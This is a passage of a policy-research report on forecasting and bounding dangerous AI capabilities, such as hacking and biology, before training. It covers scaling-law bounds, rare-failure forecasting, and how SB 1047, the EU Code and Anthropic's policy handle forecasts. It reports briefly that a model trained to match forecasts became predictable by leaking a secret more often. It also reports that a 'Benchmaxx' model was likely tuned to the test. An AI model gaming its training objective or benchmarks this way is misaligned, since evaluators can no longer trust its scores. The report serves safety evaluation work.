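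### Removing hacking material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep an ability low instead of forecasting it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

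Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This matters for Miotti's idea of guaranteeing a limit by keeping a subject out of the training data. Much of Kimi's hacking ability may have come from ordinary material on programming and networks, or Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the attack material. Krajewski's models, trained only on web text, did stay near chance on code, but leaving out all code would make a model useless for most of what Moonshot's customers want.

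Moonshot has also published the model's weights (the values of its parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can train it on the missing material. The 81% score is for the model as released and doesn't limit what modified versions could score.

### Biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

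That is an error of at least five years, on a question the participants took seriously. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached this level. The error shows that a regulator can't safely rely on expert opinion when there is no curve to extrapolate. It doesn't show that extrapolation would have failed, because the forecasts were personal judgements rather than curves fitted to smaller models.

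The test score then turned out to be a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Only about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

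A forecaster who correctly predicted o3's virology score and treated it as a measure of danger would therefore have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped novices. The trial provides little evidence about people with laboratory training or about the stronger models released since.

Trials like this take months, and new models come out faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores instead:

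U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

Each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* is a weight fitted to the results of earlier human trials. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the formula predicted an uplift above a set level.

So far this is a proposal without the data to fit it. Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing uplift studies have too few participants, lack control groups or use methods too different to compare. They also suggest a modest standard for proxy tasks, which is that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A proxy that only just met this standard would reduce the typical prediction error by about 13%. To use the formula before training, a developer would also have to forecast every benchmark score.

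### Do weaker abilities give enough warning?

Many company safety policies rest on a more modest forecast: weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before a dangerous one, so a developer who tests regularly and finds none can safely train a somewhat stronger model. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this works only if the dangerous ability is impossible without the precursor, testers can bring out the precursor, and the gap between the two, in compute and in time, is large enough for someone to notice the precursor and stop. They argue that nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap or showing that it exists. One underlying improvement could produce both abilities together, and a better algorithm could close the gap with no increase in compute.

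In biology, models gave expert-level answers on the virology test before anyone had demonstrated a large benefit to novices, so the warning was early if the danger is still to come. It is less clear that a model must do well on such a test before it becomes dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that a language model also trained on genetic data might find biological threats that people have missed. Such a model might never do well on questions about laboratory practice.

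Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and its models seem to have crossed it without the company recognising it. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, about a year after progress at Anthropic had begun to speed up.

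Hacking abilities appeared in roughly the order that the assumption requires. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them and got through the weakly defended network, and a later model got through the hardened one. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the hardened network, so that score alone gave no sign that the next model would succeed every time. The warning had to come from the easier network, and it left little time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, about five months after Mythos Preview, and AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the harder test.

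## How can a forecast be turned into an upper limit?

The margin in the one-sided prediction bound described at the start came from the errors of earlier forecasts of the same kind. A developer with only a few small models has to work out the margin from those models, and that margin grows quickly with the size of the planned run.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer trains five models with 10^21, 10^21.5, 10^22, 10^22.5 and 10^23 FLOP and scores them on a set of hacking exercises. The planned model will use 10^25 FLOP.

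1. Convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The fitted line gives a score of 2.9% at 10^22 FLOP, or −3.51 in log-odds. It rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute.
2. Extend the line. The planned run is three tenfold increases above 10^22, so the log-odds rise by 1.5 to −2.01. Converting back gives a forecast of 12%.
3. Calculate the typical error of that forecast, in log-odds, as s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S). Here *s* is 0.2, the typical distance of the five models from the line, and *n* is 5. The exponent of the planned compute, *x*, is 25, and the average exponent of the five models, *x̄*, is 22. *S* is 2.5, the sum of the squared distances of the five exponents from their average. The result is 0.2 × √(1 + 0.2 + 3.6), or 0.44.
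4. Multiply by a factor for the confidence required. For a line fitted to five points, statistical tables give 2.353 for 95% and 4.541 for 99%, so the margins are 1.03 and 1.99.
5. Add each margin to the forecast and convert back. The 95% bound is −0.98 in log-odds, or 27%. The 99% bound is −0.02, or about 50%.

The first term under the square root accounts for the planned model's scatter around the line. The second accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the third for uncertainty about its slope. Only the third grows with distance from the middle of the data, which is at 10^22 FLOP. It is zero there, and by 10^25 FLOP it is three times as large as the other two together.

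Lourie and colleagues explain the effect for loss laws by writing the forecast as a weighted sum of the measurements, and the same algebra applies here. For a forecast in the middle of the data, each of the five models has a weight of 0.2. For a forecast at 10^25, the largest model has a weight of 1.4 and the smallest a weight of −1. If the smallest model does badly by chance and the largest does well by chance, both results raise the forecast, and the opposite results lower it.

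The same calculation gives these bounds at other amounts of compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Forecast | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4.7% | 8% | 13% |
| 10^24 | 7.5% | 15% | 27% |
| 10^25 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 18% | 45% | 73% |

These scores are for models without post-training. If the developer expects post-training to raise scores as much as ten times the compute would, the planned model belongs in the last row, with a forecast of 18% and bounds of 45% and 73%. The full bound claim at the start also allowed only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, which requires a factor of about 10.2 in step 4. Even before any allowance for post-training, the bound at 10^25 is then 92%, which is too high to reassure anyone.

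Training more small models would lower the bounds considerably. With ten models at each of the five sizes and the same scatter, the 95% bound at 10^25 would fall to 17% and the one-in-a-thousand bound to 22%.

All of these bounds assume that the log-odds follow a straight line. If the true slope tripled beyond 10^23 FLOP, just past the largest of the small models, the planned model would score about 50%, however many small models the developer had trained. Training fifty would make the developer more confident in a bound of 22%, but it wouldn't make the line any more likely to continue. The data don't show which shape is right, as with the two reinforcement-learning curves that fitted equally well and then diverged. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* makes a similar point about loss, where an error band usually assumes the formula is correct and may also treat the irreducible loss as known.

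### Measuring the margin from past errors

A common shortcut is to refit the curve many times to random samples of the small models and report how much the forecasts vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that this underestimates the uncertainty, because it measures how much the fitted curve could move but leaves out how far a new model may fall from the curve. In the example with fifty models, a margin based on the curve's uncertainty alone would be about half as wide as it should be.

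It recommends conformal prediction instead, which sets the margin from actual forecast errors and doesn't require them to follow a normal distribution. The developer fits the curve to some of the existing models, uses it to forecast others that were left out, and sorts the errors by size. For a 95% bound, the margin is an error at least as large as about 95% of the others.

This method works only if the next error is like a random draw from the earlier ones. A developer extrapolating to more compute therefore has to measure errors on past forecasts that also extrapolated to more compute, presumably over a similar distance. The method also needs at least 19 past errors for a 95% bound, 99 for a 99% bound, and 999 for a 99.9% bound. A developer could collect that many by forecasting tiny models, but those forecasts would no longer resemble the one the developer needs to bound.

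Forecasts would have some error even if the curve were known perfectly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated 95% prediction intervals for models on two public leaderboards, each time leaving out data from the model being predicted and its relatives of the same size. Nearly all the intervals contained the real score. Most were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). Their width came mainly from real differences between models, which more data would not remove.

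### A limit drawn through the best models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate an upper limit directly from thousands of finished models. They used about 5,000 published results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with public weights, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. For each of six tests, they compared models' scores after post-training with the pre-training compute of the models they were built on. They then fitted this curve, which 98% of models should fall below:

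q = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

Here *q* is the limit and *z* is the logarithm of compute. The curve rises from *y₀* to *y₀* + *H*, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure weights a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. This keeps the curve near the top of the scores, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle.

The scores come from models that many different people had already post-trained, so this limit includes the usual gains from post-training. The invented example used a guessed factor of ten for those gains.

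To test whether the limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next.

| Test | Estimated limit at 10^24 FLOP | Result in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70% | Within 2 points of the 98% target |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Within 2 points |
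| MuSR | 54% | Within 2 points |
| GPQA | 42% | Within 2 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Too many models above the limit at first |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% | Later models kept passing the limit |

(The estimates at 10^24 FLOP come from a fit to all the periods together.)

An error of two percentage points is small for a company planning its budget, but it matters more for a limit that only 2% of models should exceed, because the true share could be 4%, twice what the developer declared. Compute also explains less than one might expect. Across the six tests, a flat limit that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

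The 2,400 extra models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026, were a further check. Many came out after the leaderboard closed. On every test except MATH Level 5, none of them scored above the leaderboard limits, even though a 98% limit allows a few models to do so. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training recipe could still raise scores at the same compute. They would notice this only after such models existed, when too many new models passed the old limit.

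The tests across periods also excluded any later model whose compute was outside the range of the earlier ones, to avoid extrapolating. The results are good evidence that a limit can hold for models from the next period within the same compute range, but they don't show that it would hold for a model trained with more compute than any in the data, which is the case that regulators worry about most.

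A 98% limit is also set so that one model in fifty will exceed it. The leaderboard sample included 633 models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so about 13 of them should exceed such a limit. If 100 people each post-train a new model, and each model independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A developer who claims that no further training by anyone will lift the model over the threshold needs a limit for the best of the resulting models.

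Zhang and colleagues chose not to model the highest score because it depends on how many people try and can be set by a single odd result. One version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version scored 36%. The top version's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", so training aimed at the benchmark may well explain its score, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate. Ignoring this result is sensible when forecasting what a competent team can expect to achieve, but setting a safety limit would require finding out whether the ability was real.

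### Limits on rare worst cases

An average score also doesn't show how a model behaves on its worst inputs. A model that gives dangerous help once in a million requests will look harmless in a test of 1,000 requests, then give that help many times a day once it is widely used. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from tests in which none occurred.

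They start with the probability that a given request, or query, will produce the unwanted behaviour. It may be tiny, but it is rarely zero, so a query that the model refuses still carries information. The method has four steps:

1. Measure this probability for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which stretches out the differences among small probabilities.
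3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The straight line in step 3 amounts to this formula:

Q(n) = e^(−c/n^γ)

*Q(n)* is the success probability reached by only one query in *n*, and *c* and *γ* are constants. The formula has the same form as the PassUntil formula for rare successes, with the number of queries in place of model size. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 succeeds 6 times in a million and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 3 times in 10,000, so −ln *Q* falls from about 12 to 8. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 will succeed about 3% of the time, and the worst in a million about 9%.

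Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, explains why straight tails are common. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many random values approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores will be of that type, or that 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail.

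Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

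A developer would have to add a margin to the forecast, because a limit that is exceeded a third of the time is not an upper limit. Jones and colleagues don't provide a margin and list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, while real use may involve billions of queries.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above that layer would not reveal it.

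*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecasts: the tail stays straight out to the scale of real use, and the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. If the test prompts have nothing in common with those hundred, no curve fitted to the test results can predict the failures.

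A test of the method used toxic prompts written by real users and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its worst results on a large set of inputs match the forecast from a small set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But the training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become easy to predict by failing reliably. Without one, and with a fixed split between the small and large sets, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

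A more basic problem for a claim made before training is that these methods need the finished model. A developer could measure the tails of small models and extrapolate the constants *c* and *γ* to the planned one. But this would mean extrapolating first in compute and then in queries, and errors in the first step would grow in the second. Jones and colleagues tested only models that already existed.

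### A wider margin

The most direct way to strengthen a limit is to require more confidence or add a larger allowance for later improvements. Suppose the capability threshold in the invented example is a score of 28%. A developer who needs 95% confidence can train with 10^25 FLOP, where the bound is 27%. At 99% confidence, the developer can use at most about 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also allows for post-training worth ten times the compute, the limit falls to about 10^23 FLOP, no more than was used to train the largest of the small models.

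A rule that requires wide margins would therefore rule out some models that would probably have been harmless. The forecast for the model with 10^25 FLOP, for example, was only 12%, less than half the threshold. The rule would most restrict developers whose forecasts rest on few small models or noisy tests, which would also give developers a reason to forecast more carefully.

A wider margin protects against the kinds of error used to calculate it, but not reliably against a break in the curve or a new training method that improves the model by more than the margin allows for. The developer can add something extra for such surprises, but can't calculate how much from the small models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers requires a developer about to release a model to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in its tests and the risk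 that someone will get around its safeguards.

Relying on a method's tendency to forecast too high is also unsafe. The rare-behaviour method forecasts too high on average when the tail is straight, but Schwarzer and Niekum call this bias "not a reliable margin" because its size depends on the tail's shape and how far the forecast extends. They prefer an accurate forecast to which the developer deliberately adds a margin.

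### Smaller steps

A developer can also shorten the extrapolation by training models of intermediate size. Suppose the developer in the example trains three more models, using 10^23.5, 10^24 and 10^24.5 FLOP, and refits the line after each. If the new results follow the original line with the same scatter, the 99% bound for the planned model falls from 50% to 23%, and the one-in-a-thousand bound falls from 92% to 33%.

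The intermediate models also test the shape of the curve, which a wider margin can't do. If the slope had tripled after 10^23 FLOP, the model with 10^24 FLOP would score about 18%. That is above the forecast of 7.5% and the 95% bound of 15% based on the original five models, so the developer would know that something had changed before starting the largest run.

Short steps also make the choice of formula less important. When Krajewski and colleagues tried Caballero's formula with breaks on their 6.7-fold extrapolation, its average error was less than 3 points, nearly as low as that of their own formula. But the fit left out scores near the level of guessing, so the test doesn't show that short steps make the start of a new ability predictable.

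The three extra models would use about 45% as much compute as the planned run. A single intermediate model at 10^24 would use 10%. If the developer instead doubled the compute with each model, the earlier models together would use nearly as much as the final one. For a company racing its competitors, the time needed to train and test each model may matter more than the compute.

Testing one model repeatedly as it trains is cheaper. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of part of the EU Code, asks developers to run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by training compute, among other things. But a partly trained model can look weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, because the developer has not yet lowered its learning rate.

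Scaling up in small steps fails when an ability appears within a single step, as happened on AISI's hardened network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A small increase in compute can also bring a large increase in ability if the developer changes the post-training or tools at the same time. The developer learns that the limit has been exceeded only after training a model that exceeds it. That may be acceptable if the model is slightly over the threshold and stays in a secure laboratory, but it is less acceptable if the model is far over.

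The developer also makes a new promise before each step, instead of a single promise at the outset that the final model will stay below the threshold. With four steps and independent 95% bounds, there is a 19% chance that at least one promise will be false.

### Comparison with a tested model

The third approach is to argue that the planned model will be weaker than one already tested. If the stronger model is below the threshold, the planned one should be too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists comparison with other systems as one possible basis for a safety argument. The advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't have to extrapolate beyond the largest model tested.

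Regulators already accept a version of this for finished models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer can be excused from publishing summaries of its safety work if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A developer also doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A developer that makes the comparison before training can't test the new model, so it has to infer the model's weakness from compute, data and training recipe.

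Using less compute than an earlier model is poor evidence that a new model is weaker if the training recipe has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98% limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between 2022 and 2026, the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. By 2026, a 13-billion-parameter model could therefore be far better at hard mathematics than the much larger models of 2022.

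A model trained with less compute can also be stronger at the task of concern, even though its general score will tend to be lower. Like Ruan's team, Zhang and colleagues reduced the test scores to a few general factors. Three of these accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first, the general score, clearly rose with compute.

Even the ranking of two finished models can depend on how many answers the testers sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With repeated sampling, Llama at first looked safer than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. After 10,000, Llama had given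 at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. These results measure how reliably the models refuse rather than what they can do, but a ranking by rare successes at hacking could reverse in the same way.

Any mistake in the original test also carries over to the comparison. If the testers failed to bring out the stronger model's full ability, the planned model could be weaker and still be over the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves open how to account for improvements made after release in such arguments. A new tool could lift both models over the threshold without changing which is stronger.

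The argument is most convincing when the developer copies the tested model's data and recipe, uses less compute throughout, and applies the same post-training and tools. Such a model may be cheaper to run or suit a developer in another country, but it offers no advance in ability. The developer of the world's most capable model can't use this argument, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

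## What advance evidence have laws and company policies accepted?

In 2024 California came close to letting developers of the largest AI models exempt themselves from most of a safety law by predicting, before training, that a model would not be dangerous. Legislators removed that option before the final vote. Most later rules and company policies use forecasts as a reason to take precautions early.

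Using a forecast to justify waiving security takes much stronger evidence than using it to justify adding security. Suppose a forecast leaves a 5% chance that a planned model will be able to break into defended networks. The developer has good reason to strengthen security before training, because a false alarm would waste only time and money. But if many developers waived security based on forecasts like this, about one in twenty would end up with a dangerous model and no protection around it.

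### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Early versions also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024 on common benchmarks, so some developers would have needed a forecast to find out whether the bill applied to them.

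The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, offered an exemption to a developer who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a planned model would have a hazardous capability. One example was enabling a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, if the attack would be significantly harder without the model. The developer also had to exclude the possibility that the model would come close to such a capability, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications such as further training, new tools, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

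This is the full bound claim described at the start, except that it lacks a time limit and a stated probability of being wrong. It includes the difficult last step from the trained model to everything people might later do with it.

The exemption changed several times in about two months:

| Version | What a developer could claim before training | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 April | A "positive safety determination", which every developer had to consider | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" |
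| 16 April | A "limited duty exemption", which a developer could choose to seek | The same |
| 5 June | The same exemption | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Nothing | None |

A developer without the exemption could still train the model, but first had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included specific tests. An exempt developer only had to send the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its decision.

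Under the bill, a planned model could qualify for an exemption if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than either a model that already had an exemption or a smaller one that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities. This comparison requires a forecast for every benchmark. If a planned model has a 95% chance of scoring lower on each of ten benchmarks, independently, the chance that it scores lower on all ten is about 60%.

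A developer that made an honest mistake would still have complied with this part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. That makes relying on a forecast less risky for the developer, but the model would still have been unprotected during training, when someone might have stolen it. Exempt developers also would have had no duty to plan tests, so they could easily have failed to discover their mistakes.

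In the 5 June version, the California Legislature replaced the duty to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability with a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. It defined the phrase only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Neither wording gives a numerical confidence level. In the earlier invented example, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raised the upper limit from 27% to 92%, and a developer could have called either level reasonable.

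The exemption was removed two weeks later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives two reasons, one of which is that the bill would have developers assess a model "before it exists". The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it but could not train the model until after making the determination.

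The Chamber was right about the evidence, but it misjudged the bill's effect. A developer that couldn't support the claim could still train its model if it followed the bill's precautions, and the earlier versions of the bill let it seek the exemption again after testing the finished model. The catch-22 applied only to developers that wanted to avoid the precautions from the start.

The committee's other reason was that the bill treated all models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This is less convincing, because the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 FLOP may turn out to be "completely harmless". Without an exemption based on forecasts, the developers of harmless models would have to follow the same rules as everyone else. The committee thought this burden was small, describing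 the remaining duties as basic risk assessments.

The bill still required some prediction. Before training, a developer had to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the developer could support that assurance with safeguards and planned tests as well as a forecast, and had to assess the finished model before using or releasing it.

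In August, legislators weakened the standard again, to "reasonable care", and passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected to using compute as a stand-in for danger, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill he vetoed no longer contained the exemption.

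California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. According to METR, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law has no exemption for developers that predict their model will be harmless.

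### Compute thresholds in place of a forecast

With a compute threshold, a regulator doesn't have to judge a forecast of a model's capabilities. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, notes that training compute is strongly correlated with risk, easy to measure and verify, and possible to estimate before development begins. A developer has to reserve the chips in advance, and such large spending is hard to hide.

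The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that could create "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer. These include notifying the European Commission once the developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

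The threshold is based on training computation rather than capability, and the committee in California expected errors in both directions. It thought that better data and methods might one day enable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to cause serious harm, while models trained with ten times as much might be harmless. It therefore wanted a state agency to be able to revise the bill's threshold from 2027. The estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier suggest that such revisions would have to be frequent.

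Compute is an even poorer guide when a model is trained further. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning up to that threshold. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. A leaked estimate of GPT-4's training data was 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. A threshold for fine-tuning compute can therefore be far above the amount that makes a safe model unsafe.

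These weaknesses are tolerable when a compute threshold is used to trigger precautions, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some extra testing. But the threshold also exempts every developer below it, without any evidence about what their models can do. That exemption is justified only while the threshold is well below the compute that a dangerous model would need, and setting it there requires the kind of forecast that the threshold was meant to avoid. *Certified Safe* partly allows for this by letting the regulator include models slightly below its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or well below it if they have a new design or unusual projected capabilities.

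### Capability estimates in a training licence

*Certified Safe* bases its licensing process on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would apply to a new federal regulator for a training authorisation. The application would describe the model and its data, the compute for each stage of training, the security of the data centres, and the safety measures. It would also include a series of capability forecasts.

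The forecasts would work as follows:

1. The developer predicts the model's performance, for instance on benchmarks, at several checkpoints during training. Each prediction comes with a tolerance range.
2. It supports the predictions with scaling laws, results from earlier models and the expected effect of any changes in design. The regulator is unlikely to approve the application if it can't verify the reasoning.
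3. The regulator uses the predicted capabilities to decide which safety and security measures the developer needs during training.
4. At each checkpoint, the developer tests the model, after fine-tuning or other elicitation. If a result is outside the range, it revises the later predictions.
5. If the revised predictions are much higher, the developer has to strengthen its precautions. In an extreme case, such as a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator can stop the run.

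According to the proposal, this should encourage accurate forecasts. A developer who overestimates its model's capabilities pays for security it doesn't need, and one who underestimates them risks a pause or closer scrutiny.

Whether these incentives balance depends on the costs. Suppose better security costs $50 million upfront, while a forecast that proves too low costs $200 million in delays and late upgrades. A developer who cares only about cost will predict low whenever it thinks the chance of incurring the $200 million is under 25%. For it to pay for the security even when that chance is as low as one in a thousand, a forecast that proves too low would have to cost $50 billion, or 1,000 times as much as the security. The regulator therefore has to check the forecast and can't rely on the incentives. A developer could also protect itself by asking for wide tolerance ranges, which the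 proposal permits for especially novel models.

The forecast determines how much protection a model gets, so a low forecast excuses the developer from some precautions. But this applies only during training, when checkpoint tests can reveal a mistaken forecast. Permission to deploy the model depends on experiments with the finished system. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that predicting capabilities from loss, as Du and colleagues do, won't necessarily detect new emergent ones.

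### What the EU Code asks about future models

Developers of models above the EU threshold can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code has them divide each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. As quoted by METR, it requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

The Code then requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They have to justify the estimate and explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

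This forecast is of a date, so a developer could answer "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" without saying which model it has in mind or how much compute that model will use. The estimate is useful for planning because, under the Code, developers also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, and some of these take a long time to build. The Commission can therefore see when a company expects to reach a tier within a year but has no safeguards for it. A distant date doesn't excuse a developer from assessing its next model, though. The Code's lighter treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" depends on comparison with a model that already exists.

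### Anthropic's safety buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, handled forecast uncertainty with a fixed margin. Anthropic was to set its tests so that a model that passed would still be safely below the dangerous level if it had been trained with six times as much effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of post-training improvements.

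The buffer was just about large enough to cover both kinds of improvement together. Anthropic informally estimated post-training progress at a tripling each year, or a factor of about 1.3 in three months. Combined with a fourfold increase in effective compute, three months of this progress would give a factor of 5.3, but six months would give 6.9, which exceeds the buffer.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. It wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with an "informal" estimate of how further scaling and research would affect the results, and an argument that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't justify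 the number six, but it exchanged a rule that outsiders could check for its own opinion of what counts as "sufficiently far", which they can't check.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

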